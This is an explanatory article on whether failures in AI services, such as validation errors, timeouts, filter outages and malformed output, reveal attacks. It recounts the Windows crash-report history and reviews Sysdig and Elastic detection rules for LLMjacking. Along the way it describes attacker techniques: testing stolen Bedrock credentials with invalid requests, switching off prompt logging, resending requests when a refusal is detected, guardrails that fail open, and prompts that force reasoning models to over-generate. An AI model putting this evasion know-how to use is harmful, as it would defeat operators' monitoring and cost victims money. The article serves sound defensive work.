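# Using system failures to detect attacks on deployed AI models

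## What can fail when a deployed model answers a request

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the lab that developed it can use, through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Companies that run these services surround the model with other software. A gateway checks who is making each request. Safety checks, which many vendors call guardrails, run outside the model, inspect prompts or outputs, and can block them; the usual kind is a content filter. Monitors later review the records for signs of misuse.

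All of this software sometimes fails. A failure is any event in which a component does not do its job, such as a timeout, a crash, an error or a garbled output. Failures interest security teams because people who test a system for weak points can cause them, so a record of failures might show that an attack is under way. They also matter because a harmful request may go through uninspected when the component that fails is a safety check.

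### The path of one request

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot to move her flight. The chatbot sends the request to a model hosted by an AI company and gets back a reply with a three-digit response code. Codes that begin with 2 mean success, codes that begin with 4 mean the problem is with the request or its sender, and codes that begin with 5 mean the problem is with the service. The traveller sees only an answer or a message such as "something went wrong", but the operator, meaning whoever runs the service and reads its logs, sees the code and any detail that comes with it.

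The request first reaches the gateway, which checks the chatbot's key (the secret string that identifies the account), permissions and budget. LiteLLM's *Error Reference*, part of the manual for a gateway that developers put in front of models from many companies, lists the errors that can occur before a request goes any further. They include a bad key (401), a model that the account may not use (403) and an oversized request (413). The gateway is working correctly when it returns these errors, but it can also crash or lose contact with the model behind it. UC San Diego's *Errors and retries*, a guide for developers who use the university's gateway, defines codes 500 to 504 as a failure of either the gateway or the provider, so the code alone does not show which one failed.

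Errors this early in the path are easy to miss. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out models, a request can fail before the system has identified which model it was for. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* warns that the metrics for such a request include no model name, so an operator who filters the charts by model can undercount errors. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* says that Cloudflare, a separate network company, rejects oversized requests before they reach the API's servers.

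The input filter checks the request next. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how this works on Azure OpenAI. A set of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) checks both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades them on a four-step scale from safe to high. The default threshold is medium. A separate classifier checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its rules. If the traveller's message triggers one of these classifiers, the chatbot receives an HTTP 400 error instead of an answer.

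The filter is also a set of models running on busy machines, so it can be slow, overloaded or down. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists separate counts for the guardrail's own server errors and for throttled calls, which the system rejected to limit the load. The traveller may not notice when a filter breaks. Whether the operator notices depends on whether the log records that the filter ran, and not only what it decided.

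The model then writes its answer, and some failures at this stage return an error code. Anthropic uses 500 for an unexpected internal error, 504 for a timeout and 529 for overload, though some timeouts also come back as 500. Other failures arrive with a 200, the code for success. The model may produce malformed output, such as garbled text, endless repetition or an unreadable tool call. (A tool call is a structured instruction from the model to other software, in this case to rebook the flight.) Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists the unreadable tool call as a separate reason why a model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes two more cases: answers that hit a length limit in the middle of a tool call, and answers with no content at all, which often result from how a developer arranged the messages. The traveller gets a blank reply or a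 booking that never changes, while an operator who watches only the codes sees a success.

An output filter checks the answer before or while the service sends it. Microsoft explains that on Azure a filtered answer normally comes back empty, with HTTP status code 200 and "content_filter" in the field that gives the reason for stopping. If the service streams its answers, sending them piece by piece as the model writes, the user may read two sentences before the text stops. The output filter can break in the same ways as the input filter.

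A request can also fail while the answer is being delivered. Some networks drop connections that stay idle for too long, and Anthropic notes that a streamed answer can run into an error after the HTTP 200 success code has been sent. A log that keeps only the first code will then record a success even though the user never received the full answer. Retries can inflate the error count. Anthropic's official software library retries a request twice by default after a temporary fault, so a single click can produce three errors if the fault persists.

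The last component is account-level monitoring, which judges a user by a history of requests rather than by one request. Microsoft runs its filters while the request waits, whereas its abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. In Microsoft's description, classifiers first label harmful content. Algorithms then score each customer's pattern by the frequency and severity of such content and any signs of intent, such as recurring jailbreak attempts. Some of the flagged text goes to review, usually by AI models but by staff in harder cases. If the review confirms abuse, the customer gets an email and may lose access.

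This monitor can fail without any user noticing. It can't work if the logs never arrive, so the count of failed log deliveries that AWS publishes is worth a separate alarm. The monitor can also lack the detail it needs. Microsoft offers its business customers a report on potentially abusive users, but the report relies on the user information those customers send with each call. An airline that sends none will learn little about which traveller did what. Some gaps are deliberate, because customers with highly confidential data can apply to have human review switched off, and Microsoft concedes that detection may then be less accurate.

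### Failure, block, refusal and rate limit

Operators' dashboards often mix failures with three other outcomes: blocks, refusals and rate limits. A block occurs when a safety check stops a request as designed, even if the user sees an error. A refusal occurs when the model declines a request in its answer. A rate limit caps how much an account may send or spend in a given period, and a service that rejects a request over the cap is also working as designed.

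Vendors use these words differently. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses the label "refusal" for answers that a classifier cut short, which are blocks under the definitions above. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text with no label. Google Cloud describes an answer with an unreadable tool call as "blocked", even though the problem is its format and no safety check flagged it.

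Errors from rate and spending limits are spread across even more codes and categories. OpenAI returns a 429 both for requests that come too fast and for an empty credit balance. A sudden jump in one customer's traffic can also produce a 503 from OpenAI with the message "Slow Down", which looks like a server fault. Anthropic returns a 400 when an organisation reaches certain spending limits it set for itself, the same code as for a malformed request. Bedrock counts requests over a service quota as client errors but counts throttled requests separately. In one part of LiteLLM, an overspent budget has the same error type as an internal fault.

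Six lines from an invented log put the outcomes side by side.

| Line | Code | What the log records | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Ended normally; filter ran | Refusal: the model wrote that it could not help |
| 2 | 400 | Content filter: violence | Block: the input filter stopped the prompt |
| 3 | 429 | Too many requests | Rate limit: the account had used up its allowance |
| 4 | 504 | Timed out | Failure: the model did not answer in time |
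| 5 | 200 | Ended by content filter | Block: the output filter stopped the answer |
| 6 | 200 | Ended normally; filter error | Failure: the answer went out although the filter never ran |

A chart of error codes would count lines 2, 3 and 4, though only the timeout is a failure. It would miss line 6, a pattern that Microsoft documents for its own service when the filter is down. AWS re:Post's *How to Create a CloudWatch Dashboard to Monitor Amazon Bedrock Inference Workloads* builds this kind of chart, combining throttled requests, client errors and server errors in one panel called "Error Rate". Such charts can also miss blocks. Anthropic cautions that responses stopped by its classifiers arrive with code 200, so monitoring based only on error rates will not show them. Anyone who wants to use failures as evidence of an attack first has to sort the log using the detail behind each code.

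### What people probe for

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a probe in its glossary as a technique for learning something about a system by attempting to access it. With an AI service, probing means sending requests to learn what the system allows, how it responds or where its checks are weak. Security testers do this with permission. Attackers usually have one of three aims, and each aim leaves a different mix of outcomes in the log.

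The simplest reason for an attacker to cause an error deliberately is to find out what a credential can access. Thieves who steal the login to a company's cloud account do not know at first whether it gives access to any AI models. If it does, they can run those models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described intruders who sent a deliberately invalid request because the type of error returned would show whether the stolen credentials had access. Such a test leaves behind a rejected request, even though the service is working properly.

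Other attackers try different requests to learn what a filter stops, so they leave mostly blocks and refusals behind. Error messages help them somewhat. When a filter on Azure stops a request, Microsoft returns the category that triggered it, and Anthropic returns a category with a short explanation. Honest developers need the same information to fix their applications.

The remaining aim is to exhaust resources. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, has two entries for this. *Denial of AI Service* covers attackers who degrade a service or shut it down, either with a flood of requests or with inputs that require a lot of useless computation. *Cost Harvesting* covers attackers who want to run up the victim's bill. "Probing" is a loose word for these attacks, since the attacker may learn little beyond how much load the service can handle. Of the three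 aims, this one is the most likely to cause failures in the strict sense, especially timeouts and overloads, and it can cause them for every customer who shares the service with the attacker.

### Failing open, failing closed and raising alarms

When a safety check stops working, the system can either let requests through unchecked, which is called failing open, or stop them, which is called failing closed. Similarly, if an office door's electric lock releases in a power cut, staff can get out but a burglar can get in, whereas if it stays locked, the burglar is kept out but staff may be trapped. The filter in line 6 of the log failed open. If it had failed closed, the user would have received an error, and the operator would have had another 500 or 503 to explain.

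Anomaly detection raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a learned or measured norm. A typical trigger is an error spike, in which the error rate for one account or the whole service rises well above its usual level.

How far to trust such an alarm depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts or requests that are hostile, and on the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts or requests that set off an alarm. Precision, the share of alarms that point to a real attack, matters most to the people who respond to alarms. A detector that seldom flags innocent users can still have poor precision if attackers are rare enough.

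### The question in dispute

Engineers and security researchers disagree about whether failures in these components indicate that someone is probing the system, and about how operators should respond to them. Some think failures are useful evidence because attacks often cause errors in the software they touch. Others think failures are mostly noise because outages, bugs and ordinary users cause so many of them that few alarms would lead to an attacker. A third group would rather monitor accounts and content, arguing that a user's requests over time reveal more about intent than server health does. A fourth group thinks operators should work on detection only after they stop safety checks from failing open, which means letting requests through when the check fails, whatever the cause.

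## The case for failures as evidence: crash reports that exposed attacks

Security engineers used failures to detect attacks long before AI services existed. They first looked at failed logins on mainframes, and Microsoft later used Windows crash reports to find an attack that nobody else had noticed. The Windows case is the best evidence that this approach works, but it also shows that tracing a failure to an attacker takes much more than the failure itself.

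### Failed passwords and profiles of normal use

An early proposal to use failures as evidence of attacks appears in James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). The security consultant James Anderson wrote the study for a client whose mainframes already kept detailed records of use, mainly for accounting, and he proposed searching these records for misuse. Someone guessing passwords leaves a series of failed logins, and Anderson thought a record of them would give security officers substantial warning. The system would count the failed logins on each port, the line through which a terminal connects, and alert an officer if the count passed a threshold.

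Most systems then kept no such records because recording so many users' activity would have taken up too much of the machine's capacity. Anderson also thought the records were dangerous to keep, since a user who mistypes a password leaves most of it in the log.

Anderson relied on unusual behaviour instead of failures to catch misuse after login. A prototype kept a history for each user, with the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of figures such as connection time and the number of characters sent. It reported any session in which a figure was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. Anderson described this as the outer five percent, though for a bell-shaped distribution it is nearer one percent. He expected nearly all reported sessions to be harmless and advised officers to investigate a user only if the unusual behaviour continued.

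The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave failures a larger role in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which shaped much of the later work on anomaly detection. Each record in her model has a field for any error that an action caused, which should be the actual error and not just the one the user sees. The model keeps profiles that count wrong passwords, attempts to run a program without permission, failed attempts to read or write a file, and programs that end abnormally because they run out of resources.

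Denning suggested comparing these counts with fixed limits. For passwords, she proposed a profile for each user and one for all users combined, each covering a few minutes at most. A user's profile would show many guesses at that account, but only the combined profile would show an attacker making a single guess at each of many accounts.

Only the abnormal endings among these events are strictly failures, and Denning illustrated what they might reveal with a narrow case, a user who deliberately exhausts resources to pass secret information to someone else. Both works are also designs for a detector, so they give reasons to expect failures to expose attackers but little evidence that they do.

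### How Windows sorts its crashes

Better evidence came from Windows Error Reporting, the system behind the box that offers to send Microsoft a report when a program crashes. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works. Microsoft launched it in 1999 to find bugs, and ten years later about a billion computers ran it. Nobody can read that many reports one by one, so the system sorts them into buckets. Ideally, each bucket holds all the crashes that one bug causes and no others.

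The sorting starts on the user's computer, which labels the crash with the program's name and version, the module (a file of code the program has loaded) where the crash happened, and the position of the instruction that failed. The computer sends this label to Microsoft. If the servers already have enough information about that bucket, as they do for more than 90% of reports, they add one to its count and collect nothing else.

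Otherwise the servers can request a minidump, a small extract from the computer's memory. It lists every module the program had loaded and includes the stack, where the program keeps track of what it is doing, along with a little of the code around the point of the crash. The servers apply about 500 rules of thumb to this information to move reports into better buckets. Microsoft therefore uses almost no resources on familiar crashes but still gets the details an investigator would want about unfamiliar ones.

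The sorting is sometimes wrong. In a test version of Office 2010, as many as 37% of the PowerPoint reports may have gone into the wrong bucket. The shorter journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* adds that up to 14% of the 2008 crashes in the Windows kernel, the core of the system, may have shared a bucket with a different bug. The engineers also assumed that any bucket with only one report was a sorting error, because in their experience real bugs always turn up more than once. This rule is sensible for fixing bugs, but an attack may also first appear as a single report.

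Some malware is obvious from the number of crashes alone. In February 2007 a malicious program called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in an endless loop, and crash reports from infected computers rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. They fell below 100,000 within three days of Microsoft releasing a fix. *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data* (2008), a blog post by the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen, ranks the causes of crashes in Explorer, the program that draws the desktop. Chen replaced the true counts with "units" he didn't define. Variants of one virus took the first six places, with a total of 29.5 million units, and the most common ordinary bug came seventh, with 50,000.

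These programs crashed computers by accident and in huge numbers. An attacker who wants to stay hidden is much harder to find.

### The DNS server that hardly ever crashed

John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, described the company's search for hidden attackers on the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. In 2007, a customer reported an attack and sent Microsoft a tool it had found afterwards. The tool exploited a flaw in the Windows DNS server, a program that translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning Microsoft hadn't known about it. The company fixed it in security bulletin MS07-029.

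Lambert and some of the engineers looked at the crash reports coming in from the DNS server. The program hardly ever crashed, and the only crashes at that point turned out to come from attacks. If someone had picked out these reports earlier, Microsoft could have known about the attacks well before the customer called.

This is the clearest case for treating failures as evidence, because there were almost no crashes unrelated to the attack. But Lambert already knew that an attack was under way and which program to check. To find the next zero-day, he would have to start without knowing either.

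He expected to find one because exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, often fail, and a failed exploit often crashes the program it targets. Many exploits corrupt a program's memory so that it jumps to instructions the attacker has put there. The attacker has to predict the memory layout, which varies. An exploit written for the English version of Windows, for instance, may fail on the Chinese version. Watson and Chin, in *Using Anomalies in Crash Reports to Detect Unknown Threats* (2014), add that Microsoft's defences had made exploits harder to carry out. One loads code at unpredictable addresses, and another stops the computer from running data as if it were code.

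### One report among a billion

Lambert estimated that Microsoft was receiving more than a billion reports a month. The buckets let his team concentrate on crashes that looked new. The team then narrowed the search to programs that an outsider can reach, such as Word through a malicious document or Internet Explorer through a web page. It also considered when an exploit would run. An attack on Word is likely to happen as the document opens, and unlikely an hour later when the user changes a spelling option. Lambert had also studied how exploits fail and could look for those patterns. These steps cut the billion reports to millions, then to hundreds of thousands, and then further.

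On September 25, 2008, he opened a crash report from Service Host, a Windows process that runs background services. Microsoft had already received millions of crash reports from this process, because worms were still attacking an older flaw, MS06-040, on computers whose owners had never installed the fix.

This report had exploit code on the stack, which could have come from one of those worms. But the exploit worked in two parts, a technique that Lambert had never seen anyone use against the old flaw. He then checked the list of loaded modules and found that the computer had the version with the old flaw repaired, so the attacker had to be using a new one.

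Microsoft could not fix the new flaw without knowing which code was wrong, and Lambert could not find it. He took the report to a colleague named Andrew, whose team was busy with flaws that others had already confirmed. Andrew did not want to pull an engineer off that work for what he expected to be a false positive, so he examined the report himself. After a couple of days he found the flaw. It let an attacker take over a computer remotely without a password, and a worm could use it to spread from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything.

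*MS08-067*, a set of slides by Mador, Childs and Misner, who worked on the response, dates the start of Microsoft's emergency process to October 6. By October 10, Microsoft planned to release a fix with its regular November updates. Meanwhile, Lambert looked for more crashes with the same features. He saw the attack spread between Malaysia, Japan and Singapore, each time downloading its next stage from the same server in Japan.

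At first there were only one or two such crashes a day, but on October 15 there were twelve. Misner, who led the crisis response, recalls in LevelBlue's *10 Years On* that this jump led to the decision to release the fix early. Microsoft raised its threat level on October 17 and published the patch, MS08-067, on October 23. About 409 million systems installed it in the first week, though the Conficker worm later used the same flaw to infect millions of unpatched computers.

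An ordinary chart of crashes would never have shown this spike of twelve. A billion reports a month is more than 30 million a day, and Glerum and colleagues put the normal variation at around 10% in either direction, or about 3 million reports. The twelve crashes stood out only because Lambert could already separate this attack's crashes from the rest.

After the release, Microsoft obtained logs from the attackers' infrastructure that showed how much the crash reports had missed. In the slides by Mador and colleagues, the crash reports account for less than a tenth of the total activity. Their daily count never exceeds 12, while the count from the logs reaches 159. The slides also date the first attacks to August 17, more than five weeks before Lambert opened his report.

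The original attacker's crashes stopped on the day the patch came out. Within about a day, new crashes involving the same flaw began to arrive from security companies studying the patch. Lambert could tell where they came from because the code triggered the flaw but did nothing to take over the computer. Crashes from criminals' tools followed a few days later. Researchers and criminals had caused the same kind of failure, so no one could tell from the crash alone who was responsible.

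The method seems to have worked more than once. Misner calls MS08-067 the first of several incidents in which Microsoft saw an attack before it became widespread. Glerum and colleagues mention a team that had spent five years using error reports to identify attacks on unknown flaws. The method also wasted a lot of effort. Lambert told Rhysider that you could spend hours on a report that looked real and turned out not to be.

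### Websense searches for a known exploit

Most of the Windows story comes from people who took part in it and remember it as a success. A study by Watson and Chin at Websense, a security company, comes from outside Microsoft and has a design that is easier to follow. They started with an Internet Explorer exploit that attackers had used in 2013 against manufacturers in Taiwan and financial institutions in Japan. They examined a failed attempt on a Windows XP machine and noted the browser version, the module and the position of the crash. They combined these details into a fingerprint and searched 16 million crash reports for similar crashes.

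Six reports from five organisations matched. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Windows Crash Reports Reveal New APT, POS Attacks* (2014), based partly on an interview with Watson, gives five reports from four organisations, collected over four months. Two of the six came from a mobile network operator, on December 10 and 16, 2013. Websense also spotted traffic to a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer. A machine at a government agency was communicating with the trojan's control server during the same period.

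The researchers then looked for crashes like those that malware causes on shops' payment systems. They found a variant of Zeus, a well-known family of malware. Most of the crashes came from a large clothing retailer in the eastern United States. The variant could steal card details from a computer's memory, but as far as Watson could tell, it had not sent any out.

Six matches in 16 million reports is few enough for an analyst to check by hand, which is a strength of the method. The result does not show how many attacks the search missed, since the fingerprint described how one exploit failed on one version of Windows. Websense was also searching for a known exploit, for which Microsoft had released a fix in October 2013. It found new victims and campaigns, which is useful but easier than finding a new flaw.

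The crashes alone did not prove an attack either. Watson and Chin write that such indicators are "rarely a smoking gun by themselves", and they supported their conclusions with evidence of malware and suspicious traffic.

### Why the crashes were informative

The DNS case suggests that a crash can be good evidence of an attack if crashes of that kind are normally rare, even when the program as a whole crashes often. Windows programs were fairly reliable in general. In a 30-day study of MSN Explorer, a Microsoft web browser, Glerum and colleagues found that less than 1% of users had any error. Service Host, however, had crashed millions of times before Lambert found his report. That report was still useful because it showed a narrow kind of crash, on computers with the old flaw repaired, that should hardly ever have happened. An analyst can therefore use crashes from an unreliable program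 if the reports are detailed enough to isolate a kind that is normally rare.

That makes the detail in the reports almost as important as the failure rate. If Lambert had known only that Service Host had crashed, he would have had no reason to investigate. He needed the contents of the stack and the list of modules. But such detail can also help attackers. Grooten (2014) points out in *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* that computers were sending many of these reports without encryption, so anyone who intercepted them could learn which software a target was running.

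The method also depends on attackers making mistakes. Lambert saw an attack only when it failed, and he did not know whether attacks failed once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand. He thought an attacker with a more reliable tool, who was careful about when to use it, might have gone unnoticed for years. A low crash count is therefore poor evidence that attacks are rare.

Finally, someone had to recognise what the report contained. The automated system reduced the reports to a manageable number, but Lambert saw that this exploit was different because he knew the usual ones for the old flaw, and Andrew found the faulty code after Lambert had failed to. In his own account, excerpted in inks' *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067* (2017), Lambert jokes that he had joined the world's smallest profession, "exploit failure engineer". A company that copied the software without hiring anyone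 with his expertise would mostly get a long list of strange crashes.

### Whether a language model has anything like a crash

Much of an AI service is ordinary software, including the gateway, the program that runs the model and the tools the model can call. These components can have the same kinds of flaws as Windows, and a failed exploit can crash them too. If one of them hardly ever crashes, its operator has good reason to examine every crash, as Microsoft had with the DNS server.

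The argument is weaker for the model itself. When a Windows program crashes, it stops, and the system records exactly where. A language model nearly always produces some text, so somebody has to decide which answers count as malformed. Endless repetition and unreadable tool calls come closest to a crash, but they can occur in ordinary use too. They are also hard to fingerprint. Websense could search for a crash at one exact position in one module, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces garbled text once may produce a normal answer the next time.

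Attacks on models are unreliable, like the Windows exploits, and someone trying to jailbreak a model may need many attempts. But a failed exploit often corrupts the program's memory and crashes it, while a failed jailbreak usually ends in a refusal or a block and leaves everything working. Refusals and blocks may be worth counting, but they are more like the wrong passwords in Anderson's study than the crashes in Lambert's. The same is true of the invalid requests that the intruders Sysdig described sent to test stolen credentials. Attempts to exhaust a service's resources are the exception because they can cause timeouts, but heavy ordinary traffic can cause them too.

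An AI operator that keeps its users' prompts may have more detail than Lambert did, because it can read the attack in plain language, while he had to reconstruct one from fragments of a computer's memory. But an operator that keeps only a response code has much less information than a Windows crash report contains.

Lambert could check a module's version and rule out the old flaw as an innocent explanation. Even with a full log, an analyst can't do the same for a language model, because nobody can trace a garbled answer to a faulty line of code or check a version number to exclude bad luck. The analyst has to read the prompt and judge what the user was trying to do, so the evidence of an attack is in the prompt, and the failure only helps the analyst choose which prompt to read.

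## Detection rules built on errors, timeouts and malformed outputs in AI services

At least two security companies, Sysdig and Elastic, have written detection rules that treat failures in AI services as useful evidence of attacks. A detection rule is a saved search that a monitoring system runs over the logs on a schedule, raising an alarm when the results cross a threshold. Anyone can install one without Lambert's knowledge of how exploits fail. A documented attack supports the rules that count errors. The evidence on timeouts comes almost entirely from laboratories, and there is very little evidence on malformed output.

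### A request designed to be rejected

On May 6, 2024, Sysdig described intrusions that it named LLMjacking (Brucato, 2024). The intruders broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials from it. They had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Azure and Amazon Bedrock. In this case, they wanted access to a Claude model on the victim's Bedrock account.

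The intruders tested whether the credentials gave access to the model by sending a request that was correct except for one setting, which had an impossible value. An access-denied error would have meant that the credentials could not reach the model. Bedrock instead returned a validation error, which it gives for badly formed requests, so the intruders knew that the model was enabled and that they could use it. Brucato found that they ran no genuine prompts at this stage.

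The attackers also checked whether the account was recording prompts and answers, which Bedrock does only if the customer turns recording on. In the traffic, Brucato found signs of a program that pools access to many AI accounts and that criminals can use to resell stolen access. The program's developers say it avoids Bedrock accounts with recording turned on.

Brucato estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in a hypothetical worst case, where thieves use the full Claude 2 quota in four regions every minute of the day. The estimate assumes a quota of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute in each region and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens.

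A case study in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) divides these intrusions into seven steps. The intruders exploited the Laravel flaw, found the credentials, entered the cloud account and obtained a tool for checking keys in bulk. The invalid requests were the fifth step, followed only by the resale service and the victim's losses. An operator who noticed the error could have shut the intruders out before they ran up a bill. The error may also have been one of the first signs in the AI service's own logs, because the break-in happened elsewhere. But MITRE's account relies on Sysdig's research, so it is not independent confirmation.

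In the best-documented example of an error exposing an attack on an AI service, the error came from Bedrock rejecting a request. Bedrock was working properly when it did this, so the example is weak evidence that crashes or timeouts would expose an attack.

Sysdig's report came with a detection rule for the open-source monitoring tool Falco. The rule issues a warning whenever a request to run a Bedrock model ends in a validation error. It has no threshold, so a single test by an intruder or a single mistake by a developer will trigger it.

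### LLMjacking since 2024

The thieves had been sending hundreds of requests a day, but their use jumped in July 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports more than 85,000 requests in total, 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed were for role-play. Newer models were also more expensive, which raised the worst-case cost estimate to over $100,000 a day.

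Some of the attackers' new methods made them harder to detect through errors. AWS introduced another way to call Bedrock models, and attackers were using it within 30 days. These calls have a different name in the logs, so a rule written for the old calls, like Sysdig's first one, misses them. Some attackers also began turning off prompt recording instead of avoiding accounts that used it.

Attackers had also begun requesting access to models that the victim had never enabled, which produced new errors. Some of the requests Sysdig saw ended in validation errors, in one example because a required field was empty.

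By 2026, some attackers no longer needed credentials. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explains that many organisations now run models on their own servers with Ollama, a widely used program that does not ask for a password by default. Researchers have counted about 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig saw someone use an open server to power an automated hacking tool that was still in development. All the tool's targets were on private networks, and Sysdig could not tell whether its developer planned to use it for crime.

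Someone who finds an open server has no stolen key to test, so they may never trigger the error that exposed the 2024 intruders. Clark expects the server's owner to see only an open port and an unusually high load. An owner who left the server open by mistake is probably not reading its logs.

### More than three errors in a minute

Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, publishes ready-made detection rules for its customers. One of them, *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* (2024), counts errors of the same type as Sysdig's rule does but ignores small numbers of them.

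The rule searches Bedrock's invocation log, an optional record of prompts and answers. It rounds the time of each entry down to the minute, keeps only validation errors, and counts them for each combination of user, cloud account and minute. It raises an alert for any count above three. The search runs every ten minutes and covers the past hour, so it examines each minute about six times and can find errors whose log entries arrived late.

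Each alert has a risk score of 73, which Elastic classes as high. The score is fixed in the rule, so four errors in a minute produce the same score as four hundred.

Elastic's description of the rule does not mention the test that Sysdig found. It suggests that the errors could come from someone trying to bypass the limits on approved models or run up the victim's bill. The second explanation is a little odd, because Bedrock produces no answer to charge for when it rejects a request. The errors themselves should cost little, and the expense would come later if the attacker found a request that worked.

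An analyst who receives the alert starts by identifying the account. Elastic then recommends looking at the account's other alerts from the past 48 hours and its attempts to use Bedrock models in the past 24 hours. If the user is a person rather than a program, the analyst should check whether the activity happened at a normal time of day. If the account seems compromised, the analyst should review its prompts and the answers it received. Elastic also advises disabling or limiting the account during the investigation.

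Elastic notes that validation errors can come from a "legitimate misunderstanding" about how to access the models. Such mistakes are easy to make because Bedrock offers models from several companies, and a setting that works with one model can cause a validation error with another. A program with the wrong setting may repeat the error on every request and pass Elastic's threshold within seconds. The threshold spares analysts from investigating every typo, but an intruder who needs only one invalid request will not pass it, so the rule can miss the test that made validation errors worth monitoring.

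The rule also depends on the invocation log, which attackers look for and sometimes turn off. Sysdig's rule uses CloudTrail, a separate AWS record of account activity, which kept running when attackers disabled the invocation log. CloudTrail does not contain the prompts, however, so an analyst who has only CloudTrail can see that the error occurred but cannot follow Elastic's recommendation to read them.

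### Denied models and guardrail violations

A thief or a confused developer can trigger the same validation error, and the same is true of access-denied errors. Elastic wrote a rule for access-denied errors, *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024), on May 2, 2024, four days before Sysdig published its report. It counts a user's failed attempts to run a model that the account isn't allowed to use, so access controls have already blocked the attempts it detects.

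Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* counts how often a user's requests or answers violated a guardrail's rules, so it tracks blocks rather than failures. A rising count indicates that the user keeps asking for things the guardrail does not allow. The rule is closer to account and content monitoring than to Lambert's search for strange crashes.

In June 2026 Elastic added *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt*, a rule for detecting thieves who try to gain access to new models. A single denied attempt triggers it. The table compares the four rules.

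| What the rule counts | When it raises an alert | Risk score | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation errors | More than 3 per user and account in one minute | 73 (high) | A user misunderstood how to access the models |
| Access-denied errors when running a model | More than 3 per user, model and account in an hour | 73 (high) | A misunderstanding or an overly strict policy |
| Guardrail violations | More than 1 per user, model and account in an hour | 47 (medium) | Someone is testing a new model or policy |
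| Denied attempts to unlock a model | 1 | 21 (low) | A new user or program does not have its permissions yet |

Elastic's scores don't seem to match the strength of the evidence. Four badly formed requests in a minute get a 73, while two requests that a filter judged to break the rules get a 47. Elastic calls a denied attempt to unlock a model a "high-signal indicator" that someone is testing the limits of a credential, but gives it the lowest score. This may be partly because the attempt failed, but an attempt to use a denied model also fails, and it gets a 73.

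None of these rules counts refusals. A refusal arrives as ordinary text with a success code, so a user who gets hundreds of them may never trigger an alert. Sysdig recovered a script that an AI model had written for one of the attackers. The script looked for phrases typical of a refusal and, when it found one, abandoned the answer and resent the request.

Blocked requests can also make an analyst suspect the wrong person. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) includes an attack that exploits the false positives of safety checks to deny people service. If an attacker causes a filter to block an honest user's requests, a rule that counts violations per user will flag the victim.

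Elastic no longer relies only on errors to catch LLMjacking. Another of its rules from June 2026, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), raises an alarm when someone lists the available models and runs one within 15 minutes, even if every request succeeds. It applies only to users with a long-term key, because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use credentials that expire quickly.

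### Timeouts and requests that exhaust a model

An attacker can try to exhaust an AI service by making the model write far more than it needs to. A language model produces its answer one token at a time and stops when it generates an end marker, so prompts that delay this marker keep the hardware busy for longer. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) warns that this slows the service for other users and can, in extreme cases, disrupt it altogether. The operator may first notice the attack as a series of timeouts.

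*Chatter Attack* (2026) tested hostile prompts on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The prompts made one small model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, up to 31.5 times longer than usual. None of the several defences tested fully prevented this.

Many of the overlong answers reached the output length limit before the model gave a valid final answer. A length limit can end an answer before the request times out. The log then shows a truncated answer, perhaps with a success code, and the number of timeouts may not rise during the attack.

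*ReasoningBomb* (2026) tests whether a detector can recognise such requests from their text. The test, run on the open model Qwen3-32B, checks the prompt and the answer separately. The last column shows how often at least one check raised an alarm.

| Type of request | Average output (tokens) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless factual questions | 1,394 | 0% |
| Harmless competition maths problems | 12,662 | 1.1% |
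| AutoDoS, an earlier attack | 5,477 | 100% |
| Engorgio, an earlier attack | 199 | 100% |
| CatAttack, an earlier attack | 5,034 | 2.7% |
| *ReasoningBomb*'s own attack | 19,698 | 1.6% |

The detector always caught Engorgio and AutoDoS, but these were not the most dangerous attacks. Engorgio had almost no effect on this model, which wrote less in response to it than to a simple factual question. AutoDoS produced long answers, but the harmless maths problems produced more than twice as much output. A time limit strict enough to stop AutoDoS would therefore also have stopped the maths problems.

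The newest attack produced the longest answers, but the detector flagged it only slightly more often than the maths problems. At those rates, an alarm would hardly help an analyst tell an attacker from someone asking a hard maths question.

Detectors also differ in which attacks they miss. *PD3F* (2025) compared several on a small Llama model. A check on the prompt caught all the AutoDoS requests but none from an attack that tampers with the model's training data. A check on the answer caught all the requests from the training-data attack but only 20% of those from AutoDoS. *ReasoningBomb* shows a similar gap for AutoDoS, with 100% detected from the prompt and 13.3% from the answer. *PD3F* also presents its own defence and reports that it was effective against all three types of attack tested.

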